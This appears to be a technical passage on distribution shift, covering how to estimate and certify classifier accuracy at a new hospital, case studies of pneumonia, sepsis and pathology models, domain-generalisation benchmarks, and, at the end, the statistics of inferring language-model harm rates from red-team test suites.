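Suppose two sets of label probabilities for B, $P$ and $P'$, both fit everything the developers know and assume. Consider a classifier that predicts pneumonia wherever pneumonia is more probable under $P$ than under $P'$, and no pneumonia everywhere else. On every X-ray where $P$ and $P'$ differ, this classifier is more likely to be right under $P$. Its accuracy at B is therefore higher under $P$ than under $P'$, and the developers cannot tell from the data which figure is correct.

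A method that works for every classifier therefore needs an assumption that leaves only one possible set of label probabilities at B. With those probabilities, the developers could also work out the best predictor for B, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding that predictor. This also means no single method is right under both covariate shift and label shift. In the outbreak, the same X-rays implied an error of 12% under one assumption and 8% under the other.

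### Estimates from confidence and disagreement

Several methods estimate the accuracy anyway, relying on regularities that often hold in practice. Garg and colleagues' method uses the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of A's test patients, the developers find the threshold that its confidence falls below for 5% of those patients, say 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 12% of B's X-rays, the estimated error at B is 12%.

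Another method trains two models on the same data with different random seeds and estimates the error as the share of B's X-rays on which they disagree. The simplest method estimates accuracy as the average confidence at B. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, in some of Garg and colleagues' experiments.

| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Confidence threshold |
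|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other datasets | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method did best in all six rows, but its gap was 7 to 18 points on the four datasets where the target contained new subtypes of the known classes. This would happen, for example, if every dog in the target belonged to a breed missing from the training data. New kinds of patient at hospital B would be a similar change.

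These methods can fail because a model can be confidently wrong, and two models can make the same mistake. If both networks mistake the scanner haze in the earlier example for pneumonia, they will agree with high confidence, and the estimated error will stay low. Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple model with one stable feature and one shortcut. In that model, the threshold method gives the exact accuracy if only the shortcut's reliability changes and there is enough data. But it can overestimate accuracy if the target lacks the most clear-cut cases.

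*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Most methods ranked performance well on artificial corruptions, such as added noise or blur, but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions, so their results probably overstate how well the methods would work in a real hospital.

### A straight line between source and target accuracy

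A third regularity connects accuracy in the source with accuracy in the target. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on data from its source domain and from a shifted one. They plotted the two accuracies against each other after applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line,

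$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b.$$

With invented values of $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.3$, models with source accuracies of 90%, 95% and 98% would have target accuracies of 77%, 85% and 91%. Every model loses accuracy, but the ranking stays the same.

$R^2$, the usual measure of how well a line fits, is 1 for a perfect fit. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on a newly collected version of the test set, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.88 for models pre-trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

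The one shift between hospitals in the study was an exception. On slides of lymph-node tissue, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation, meaning training on altered copies of the images, reduced it considerably.

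Later work found more exceptions.

- *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and on two close variants, but only about 0.6 for artistic renditions, sketches and adversarial images.
- Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with higher source accuracy did worse in the target. Anyone who picks a model by its source accuracy will then miss the best ones.
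- Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation.

The coloured digits are an extreme case of such a reversal, since the model that relied on colour had higher training accuracy but much lower test accuracy.

Even where the line holds, the developers need to find $a$ and $b$, most directly by testing several models on labelled target data. One of the methods in *ODP-Bench* instead uses how often models agree on unlabelled cases, so shared mistakes are again a problem. The line is most useful for comparing many models on a target similar to ones where researchers have already confirmed it. It cannot support a guarantee for hospital B, because B might be like the hospital in the tissue experiment.

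### Learners that may refuse a hospital

Another approach gives up on always producing an answer. In testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans and colleagues introduced in 2023, the learner receives labelled patients from A and unlabelled X-rays from B. It then either returns a classifier or refuses to certify one. In the simplest setting, one rule in the hypothesis class gives the correct label for every patient at both hospitals. The learner then has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

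- If it returns a classifier, the classifier's error at B is at most $\varepsilon$.
- If the inputs at A and B have the same distribution, it does not refuse.

For example, suppose the true rule has the form "pneumonia if the blood marker exceeds $t$", and the highest marker among A's healthy patients is 48 while the lowest among its sick patients is 52. The true cut-off then lies between 48 and 52, and every cut-off that fits A's data gives the same answer outside that gap. The learner counts how many of B's patients fall inside it. If 1% do, any cut-off in the gap has an error of at most about 1% at B, but if 20% do, the learner refuses. It will rarely refuse a hospital just like A, because with 1,000 labelled patients there is at least a 98% chance that less than 1% of A's patients fall in the gap.

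With many features, the region of uncertainty can be too large or too hard to find, so Klivans and colleagues instead compare moments, which are averages of single features and of products of up to $k$ features. If the moments at A and B differ too much, the learner outputs no classifier. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to A's labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. This works for rules that low-degree polynomials approximate well from above and below. The running time grows like the number of features raised to a power proportional to $k$. The proofs make no assumption about B's inputs, but most require A's inputs to follow a known, convenient distribution such as a bell curve, and X-rays don't follow one.

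The learner tests only the inputs. If B's doctors use a stricter definition of pneumonia, B's X-rays can still look exactly like A's, and the learner will return a classifier. The error limit therefore includes a multiple of the joint error when no rule is perfect at both hospitals, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this. Testing the inputs can replace the assumption that they are similar, but the developers still have to argue that the joint error is small.

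The newest result makes the dependence on the joint error more exact. The usual limit for a certified classifier is

$$\mathrm{err}_B(h) \le \lambda + \mathrm{opt} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\lambda$ is the joint error and $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves at A. If the hospitals are identical and the best rule is wrong on 5% of patients, $\lambda$ is 10% and the limit is 15% plus $\varepsilon$. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the middle term by asking for a classifier $h$ such that, for every rule $f$ in the class,

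$$\Pr_B[h(x)\neq f(x)] \le \mathrm{err}_A(f) + \varepsilon.$$

The developers can check this condition without any diagnoses from B. To see why it helps, let $f$ be the rule that achieves the joint error. The first step in the earlier proof of the distance bound then gives

$$\mathrm{err}_B(h) \le \mathrm{err}_B(f) + \mathrm{err}_A(f) + \varepsilon = \lambda + \varepsilon.$$

In the example, the limit falls from 15% to 10%. A learner can also achieve this when the hospitals differ, if it adds a term for the distance between their inputs. For the earlier marker rules, the bound at B falls from 5 + 4 + 5 = 14% to 4 + 5 = 9%, plus $\varepsilon$.

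The drawback of certification is that learners can refuse hospitals, and the original definition lets them refuse every hospital whose inputs differ from A's in any way, which in practice is every hospital. *Tolerant* learners must also accept hospitals whose inputs are within a small total variation distance of A's. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends efficient tolerant learning to more classes of rules, again for convenient distributions at A.

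### Learners that may refuse a patient

Refusing to predict for a whole hospital is wasteful if only some of its patients are unusual. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner abstain on individual patients. It too assumes that one rule in the class is correct at both hospitals.

1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits A's labels perfectly.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with $h$ on A's training patients but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of B's patients.
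3. If there is one, refuse every patient on whom the two disagree. Repeat step 2 with the remaining patients until no such rule is left.

The true rule is a candidate in step 2, because it agrees with $h$ on all of A's training patients. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of B's patients and the algorithm had not refused them, the search could have found the true rule and would not have stopped. In the earlier example of adults and children, the algorithm would refuse the children if the class contained rules that agree on adults and disagree on children.

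With $n$ labelled patients from A, $n$ unlabelled ones from B and a class of VC dimension $d$, the guarantee is that, with confidence $1-\delta$, at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of B's patients get a wrong answer and the learner would refuse at most $\varepsilon^*$ of A's patients, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $d = 1$ and 95% confidence, 10,000 patients from each hospital give limits of 19% wrong answers and 9% refusals. With a million from each, the limits are 2.2% and 1.1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable, so halving the limits takes about four times as many patients.

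The refusal limit applies to A's patients because no useful limit for B is possible in general. The share refused at B is at most the share refused at A plus the total variation distance between the inputs at A and B. If 30% of B's patients are children and A has none, the learner may have to refuse all of them. A better limit holds for familiar kinds of patient. Suppose the learner refuses 1% of A's patients. Then refused patients of kinds that are at most 20 times as common at B as at A make up at most 20% of all B's patients.

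The error rate is a share of all patients, including those the learner refuses, so if 2% of all patients get a wrong answer and the learner answers for only 10%, one in five of its answers is wrong. Refusals can also fall mostly on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when the training data under-represent some people, as with commercial gender classifiers that were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more diverse data, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

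The guarantee weakens quickly when no rule is perfect. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the best known trade-off. If the learner may refuse at most a share $\eta$ of A's patients, the limit on wrong answers at B is

$$\lambda_B + \frac{\lambda_A + \mathrm{opt}}{\eta} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the errors at A and B of the rule that achieves the joint error. Suppose these and $\mathrm{opt}$ are all 1%. Leaving out $\varepsilon$, the limit is 21% if the learner may refuse 10% of A's patients, 11% if it may refuse 20%, and 5% if it may refuse half. Some such cost is unavoidable, because in simple examples a 1% error at A forces either wrong answers or refusals on the order of its square root, 10%.

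*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that judging a whole hospital is computationally equivalent to judging each of its patients, if the learner has to work for every possible distribution of inputs at A. When a learner refuses a hospital, it has detected a difference between the two samples. The proof uses many such weak signals to divide the patients into regions and refuse those that contain almost only B's patients. Abstaining on single patients was already known to be hard, even for rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, so certifying whole hospitals is equally hard. The efficient algorithms' assumptions about A's inputs are therefore hard to drop. One way to avoid them is to let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees B's data.

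### Recognising unfamiliar X-rays

Many deployed systems have a simpler safeguard, a detector built from A's data alone that flags inputs that look unfamiliar and passes them to a person. Most detectors flag an X-ray if the classifier has low confidence in its answer, or if the classifier's internal features for that X-ray are far from those for the training images.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither a model's uncertainty about an input nor the unusualness of the input's features is the same as unfamiliarity. An ordinary X-ray can be ambiguous, and a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. A detector based on the network's features scored a random dog as less familiar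 than a random image of the known classes only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats.

In tests on four networks trained on ImageNet, using only the most relevant features improved detection of unfamiliar images by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the relevant features differed from one kind of unfamiliar image to another, so developers would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like to choose those features. Larger models, more data and training on examples of unusual images did not solve the underlying problem.

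There is also a no-free-lunch theorem for detection. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers a detector that sees only familiar cases in training and must later tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. No fixed number of training cases is enough to guarantee good detection if there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that could be divided into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way, and the inputs on each side could occur with any frequencies. The difficulty resembles the one in the earlier counting argument, because an X-ray missing from the training data could be a rare familiar one or an unfamiliar one.

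Assuming that no input is both familiar and unfamiliar is not enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can remain impossible under this assumption, even if the detector can use any amount of data in each situation. A guarantee becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is at least some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a training case and flag the rest. If the familiar inputs also lie in a region of limited size, the developers can fix the number of training cases in advance, although with this method that number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Someone still has to justify the assumed distance, since a child's X-ray, for example, may be close to a small adult's.

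Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar X-rays would not measure the classifier's error at B, because the classifier may classify an unfamiliar X-ray correctly and may get a familiar one wrong if B defines pneumonia differently.

### Labelling 300 patients

The direct remedy is for the developers to draw 300 of B's patients at random and confirm their diagnoses. The true error at B is then at most 7.1 percentage points above the observed error, with 95% confidence, by the single-hospital formula. If the classifier is wrong on 15 of the 300, or 5%, the formula gives an upper limit of 12.1%, and the exact binomial calculation gives about 7.6%. As with the earlier test on 200 patients, neither limit depends on how A and B are related. If the developers use the same 300 patients to choose the best of 20 classifiers, the 7.1-point margin rises to 10 points.

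The sample can also test an assumption. In the outbreak, label shift implied that 40% of B's patients were sick and covariate shift implied 27%. Among 300 patients, that is about 120 sick people under label shift and 81 under covariate shift. A developer who chose label shift if more than 100 were sick, and covariate shift otherwise, would be wrong about 1% of the time, whichever of the two assumptions was true.

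Even a few labelled cases from outside the training range can be valuable. Aguilar and colleagues also derive how often the best test can tell the sine curve from its polynomial using data from just beyond the range. With the same noise of 0.1, fewer than 150 points between $\pi$ and 4 are about as informative as 100,000 points between $-\pi$ and $\pi$.

Collecting labels takes time and money, especially if the target keeps changing, and sometimes nobody is allowed to collect them. Goldwasser and colleagues mention private messages, which a platform may have to classify without letting anyone read and label them. Where labels can be collected, 300 of them are usually a better basis for a claim about the overall error than any estimate from unlabelled data. But given the worst-case limits described earlier, 300 labels are too few to find better rules by combining them with data from A.

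A sample of 300 patients is too small to reveal much about rare failures or small groups. If the classifier fails dangerously on one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that the sample will include no such patient. If 5% of B's patients are children, the sample will contain about 15 of them, and even if the classifier is right about all 15, its error among children could be as high as 18%. When 10% of patients are sick, the rate of missed cases is estimated from only about 30 people, which gives a margin of 22 points. To learn about such groups, the developers can sample them separately and label more of them.

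The limit also applies only to the hospital as it was when the developers drew the sample. If B replaces its scanner a month later, its patients form a new domain, and the 300 diagnoses can't guarantee performance in that domain without a further assumption. Monitoring after release can reveal such a change, but only after it has begun to affect patients.

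## How predictors have performed in domains held out from training

Several research groups have used confirmed labels from new hospitals to measure how well a finished predictor worked there. Most report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Label shift changes how common the disease is but not the distribution of scores among sick patients or among healthy ones, so the AUC stays the same. If the AUC falls by more than chance can explain, something other than the frequency of the disease has changed.

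### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the networks on new patients from these two hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the AUCs.

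| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did significantly worse at the other training hospital. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%), but label shift alone would not have changed the AUC. The hospitals also produced their labels differently, which may explain part of the drop. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

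The model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of new patients from the two, far above its AUC at either hospital alone. Most of the difference came from telling the hospitals apart. About 91% of X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using no other information, therefore correctly orders 73% of pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, and ties on another 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

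Networks can easily pick up this shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The two hospitals' images therefore barely overlap, and their total variation distance is close to 1. Any guarantee based on density ratios or that distance would have been vacuous, although the models still ranked patients at the other hospital better than chance.

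To test the shortcut directly, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals and varied only the pneumonia rates. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model did about equally well on new patients from these hospitals and in Indiana. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the model did better on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but not on patients in Indiana.

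The AUC of 0.931 would have been accurate for a target that mixed patients from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, but Indiana was not such a mixture. The model's AUC in Indiana, 0.815, is as high as its AUC within each training hospital. The shortcut inflated the internal test result, but there is no clear sign that it made the model worse in Indiana.

### The same shortcut in larger models

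The networks of 2018 were small by current standards. Developers in pathology now often start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned from many unlabelled images to turn any image into a list of features. A simple classifier then uses those features to make the prediction.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models on 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, correctly identified the cancer type for 83% of patches and the medical centre for 99.3%. They also compared each patch with the 50 others whose features were most similar. For nine of the ten models, more of these shared the patch's medical centre than its cancer type.

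A model can identify the medical centre a patch came from without harm if the classifier ignores that information. To test whether it did, de Jong and colleagues examined misclassified patches and the neighbours that had caused the errors. If centres had no influence, 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, the share among the closest neighbours was above 95%. Developers who use such features assume that staining and scanners do not affect them much, but that assumption failed for these models.

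This experiment did not include a new centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a larger analysis in which Kömen and colleagues found that models trained on more data tended to be more robust. Performance still dropped across centres, even after they standardised the stains and corrected the features. Standardising the stain had restored most of the performance at one new hospital in Aguilar and colleagues' experiment, so the method can work well in a particular case but does not reliably prevent these drops.

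### Sepsis models that failed, adapted and transferred

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were identified by the model and had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

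The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the tool's lower accuracy mainly to a difference in labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could score well by relying on signs that a doctor had already reacted. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded predictions made after the intervention. This broke the developers' assumption, in effect, that the relation between inputs and labels would stay the same. But the hospital and the definition changed together, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy.

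Later work suggests that changing only the definition of sepsis can greatly change a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared one set of predictions for 198,494 hospital visits with three standard definitions and found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

Other outside tests of Epic's first model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) found that the AUCs of Epic's other tools in outside studies were also lower than Epic's own figures and varied widely.

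In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 in Cleveland, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. All four systems had trained the new version locally, so the study doesn't measure how well it would perform in an unseen hospital. It tests the weaker assumption that a hospital's next patients resemble its earlier ones. Dutta and colleagues also found support for that assumption, since their model was trained on patients seen in early 2023 and its performance did not decline between March and August 2024.

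Local training did not remove the differences between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model has no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of all cases. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the second version of the model and more than 100 still used the first.

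Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model from Duke University, transferred well. Its developers trained it on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues applied it to 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960, even though the patients, state and kind of hospital were different and the COVID-19 pandemic had begun.

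One reason may be that the study used a definition of sepsis that the developers had already worked out. It requires abnormal vital signs or blood counts, an order for a blood culture, and evidence of organ damage. Apart from the order, a computer can calculate all of this from the kinds of measurement the model takes as inputs, so the relation between inputs and labels could change only a little.

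The model's usefulness varied between departments despite its high AUCs. An earlier preprint of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports that if each department set its threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct, the model would catch 76%, 71% and 61% of sepsis cases at three departments, but only 27% at the fourth, which had the highest AUC. Sepsis was probably rarer there, which makes a given share of correct alerts harder to reach. The preprint also gives AUCs for Duke ranging from 0.83 to 0.94, so it is unclear whether the model lost any accuracy when it moved from Duke.

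A model that does well on one version of a task may not do well on another. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) tested several networks at outside hospitals. At one hospital, a recurrent network had a higher AUC than a convolutional one when neither had to predict ahead (0.864 against 0.818), but a lower AUC when both had to predict 72 hours ahead (0.631 against 0.759).

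### Benchmarks with held-out domains

Computer-vision researchers study transfer with public benchmarks, and in 2021 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz gave them a common procedure by publishing DomainBed. One of its datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers train a network on three styles, test it on the fourth, and repeat this with each style held out in turn. They try 20 random settings for each method and choose among them using images set aside from the training styles, so the test style should not influence the choice.

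WILDS, another benchmark from 2021, uses differences between domains that occur in practice. In its wildlife dataset, each automatic camera is a domain, and the task is to recognise animals in photographs from cameras not used in training (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025).

Before DomainBed, many papers had reported that specialised methods beat empirical risk minimisation on the pooled data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that this advantage mostly disappeared when they tuned every method with the same care. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that simple pooling matched or outperformed the prominent methods on several benchmarks, and *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes a similar pattern on WILDS. The earlier results on small numbers of training domains offer one explanation.

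*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods under the old procedure and a stricter one. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of six of them on five datasets. The old procedure starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The stricter one starts from networks pretrained without labels and, on the two largest datasets, tests each trained network on two domains.

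| Method | Old procedure | Stricter, same type of network | Stricter, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| SWAD (averages the network's parameters during training) | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |
| CORAL (makes features similar across domains) | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Fishr (makes training gradients similar across domains) | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
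| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |

SWAD was the only one of the ten methods to beat simple pooling by more than 0.2 points in the last column. It changes how training sets the network's final parameters, which could help in a single domain too, and does not look for features that stay stable across domains. Under the stricter procedure, switching to a vision transformer with its own pretraining raised the accuracy of simple pooling by 6.1 points, a larger gain than any method produced in any column.

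More recent work has not overturned the 2021 finding. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teterwak and colleagues in which carefully tuned versions of simple pooling remained highly competitive. Researchers have shifted their attention to pretraining, which may have already exposed the network to the test domains.

### When a held-out domain is no longer unseen

A network pretrained on ImageNet has learned from over a million labelled photographs, so if the test domain also consists of photographs, it is in effect a source domain. Yu and colleagues looked for this effect by adjusting all layers of some networks to the training domains and only the last layer of others. The networks with only the last layer adjusted depended mostly on what they had learned from ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy for each style in PACS and a standard measure of how much that style's images differ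 from ImageNet.

| Held-out style | Difference from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Adapting the rest of the network to paintings, cartoons and sketches did not improve accuracy on photographs, so the 97% is weak evidence of how well a network transfers from those three styles to a fourth. Learning from the other styles did raise accuracy on sketches, by 31 points.

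Another possible reason why training only the last layer can do as well is that adjusting the whole network can damage good features learned in pretraining, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. But on OfficeHome, a dataset of household and office objects, the advantage of training only the last layer disappeared when they used networks pretrained without labels. With labelled pretraining, training only the last layer reached 67.9% accuracy and training the whole network reached 65.5%. With one form of unlabelled pretraining, the figures were 43.4% and 57.3%. This suggests that much of the accuracy had come from the labels. Unlabelled pretraining is only a partial remedy, because the network may still have seen similar images.

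Test domains are probably less often new to models trained on images from across the web. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images and their captions, can classify pictures in standard benchmarks without being trained specifically on them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that its high accuracy may come from test data in the pretraining set. The paper also finds that the domains within a benchmark are often quite similar. It therefore proposes a harder test, in which CLIP is trained further on ImageNet and then tested on images with larger visual changes and different classes.

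Test data can also influence the choice of model, as when a researcher tries many settings and reports whichever does best in the test domain. Yu and colleagues compared this with choosing on spare training data. Choosing on the test domain raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.5% in one experiment, with photographs grouped by background, and by 0.1 to 0.8 points in three others. Even gains this small can matter, because under the old procedure CORAL came second with a lead of only 1.3 points over simple pooling. DomainBed's rule forbids such choices, but a researcher can still get around it by limiting the search to a range of settings that worked in earlier tests. The gain shrank by 35% to 79% when one setting had to serve three test domains at once.

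These leaks changed the ranking of methods. Fishr fell from third place to eighth under the stricter procedure with the same type of network, and a method called RSC rose from seventh to second.

### Does broad training transfer well enough?

Ordinary training on broad data may well be enough for many uses. Sepsis Watch kept a high AUC in another state five years later, and pathology models trained on more data were more robust. A developer who knows nothing specific about the target domain has little reason to prefer most specialised methods to better pretraining. Contamination matters less to users whose images resemble those in the pretraining data, because they do get the benefit. It mainly misleads users whose images differ, such as a hospital with an unusual scanner.

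Average accuracy across domains can hide large failures in some of them. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on clip art, infographics and paintings had an average accuracy of 40% in three new domains. It was right for 61% of photographs and 48% of sketches, but only 11% of quick doodles.

An AUC calculated over all patients can also mislead. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the overall AUC under the definition used in training was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. The model can easily rank these patients below seriously ill ones, which raises the overall AUC, much as mixing two hospitals did for pneumonia. The lower figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants warnings about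 the patients it admits.

The second argument matters more to someone who has to give a guarantee. The successes are good evidence for training on broad data, but they come from few domains. Even if the four emergency departments in Ohio were a random sample and all four counted as successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of failures among such departments would be 53%. The real evidence is weaker because all four belong to one health system. A newer pathology benchmark, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses, covers 34 medical centres. If a model succeeded at all of them, the limit would fall to 8.4% for a random sample, but these are the centres whose slides ended up in three research datasets.

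## From safety tests of language models to their behaviour in use

Before releasing a language model, its developers send it test prompts and count the harmful responses. The tests and later use are different domains. In both, an input is everything the model receives, including earlier messages, the deploying company's instructions and any tool results. The error is the probability of a harmful response.

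One part of the problem is easier than it was for hospital B, because a given input produces each response with the same probability in a test as in use, as long as nobody changes the model or its settings. But the inputs in use can be very different from the test inputs. Whether a given response is harmful can also change. An answer about drug doses may be harmless for a nurse but harmful for someone in crisis, and the input may not show which of them is asking.

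### Three conditions for a claim about use

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out what developers need before they can infer a model's behaviour in use from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

- There are enough tests to detect harm at the rate that matters.
- The test inputs represent the inputs in use.
- The model's good behaviour extends beyond the tested items, for example to the same request in other words.

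Kaur compares the number of tests in eight public suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Kaur's calculations use assumed harm rates, so the results describe the suites and not any particular model. One suite, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful response to any of them, its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would have a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful responses, while one with a rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance.

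Comparing two models takes more data. If a new model halves the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the eight suites would detect the improvement between 15% and 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

These figures assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many variants of one template. If the prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur also gives a real case where the unit of counting matters. Anthropic sampled five responses from its Claude 2 model to each of 328 prompts, and reported that 4 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. This is a count of prompts, but users receive single responses, and the published figures don't show how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

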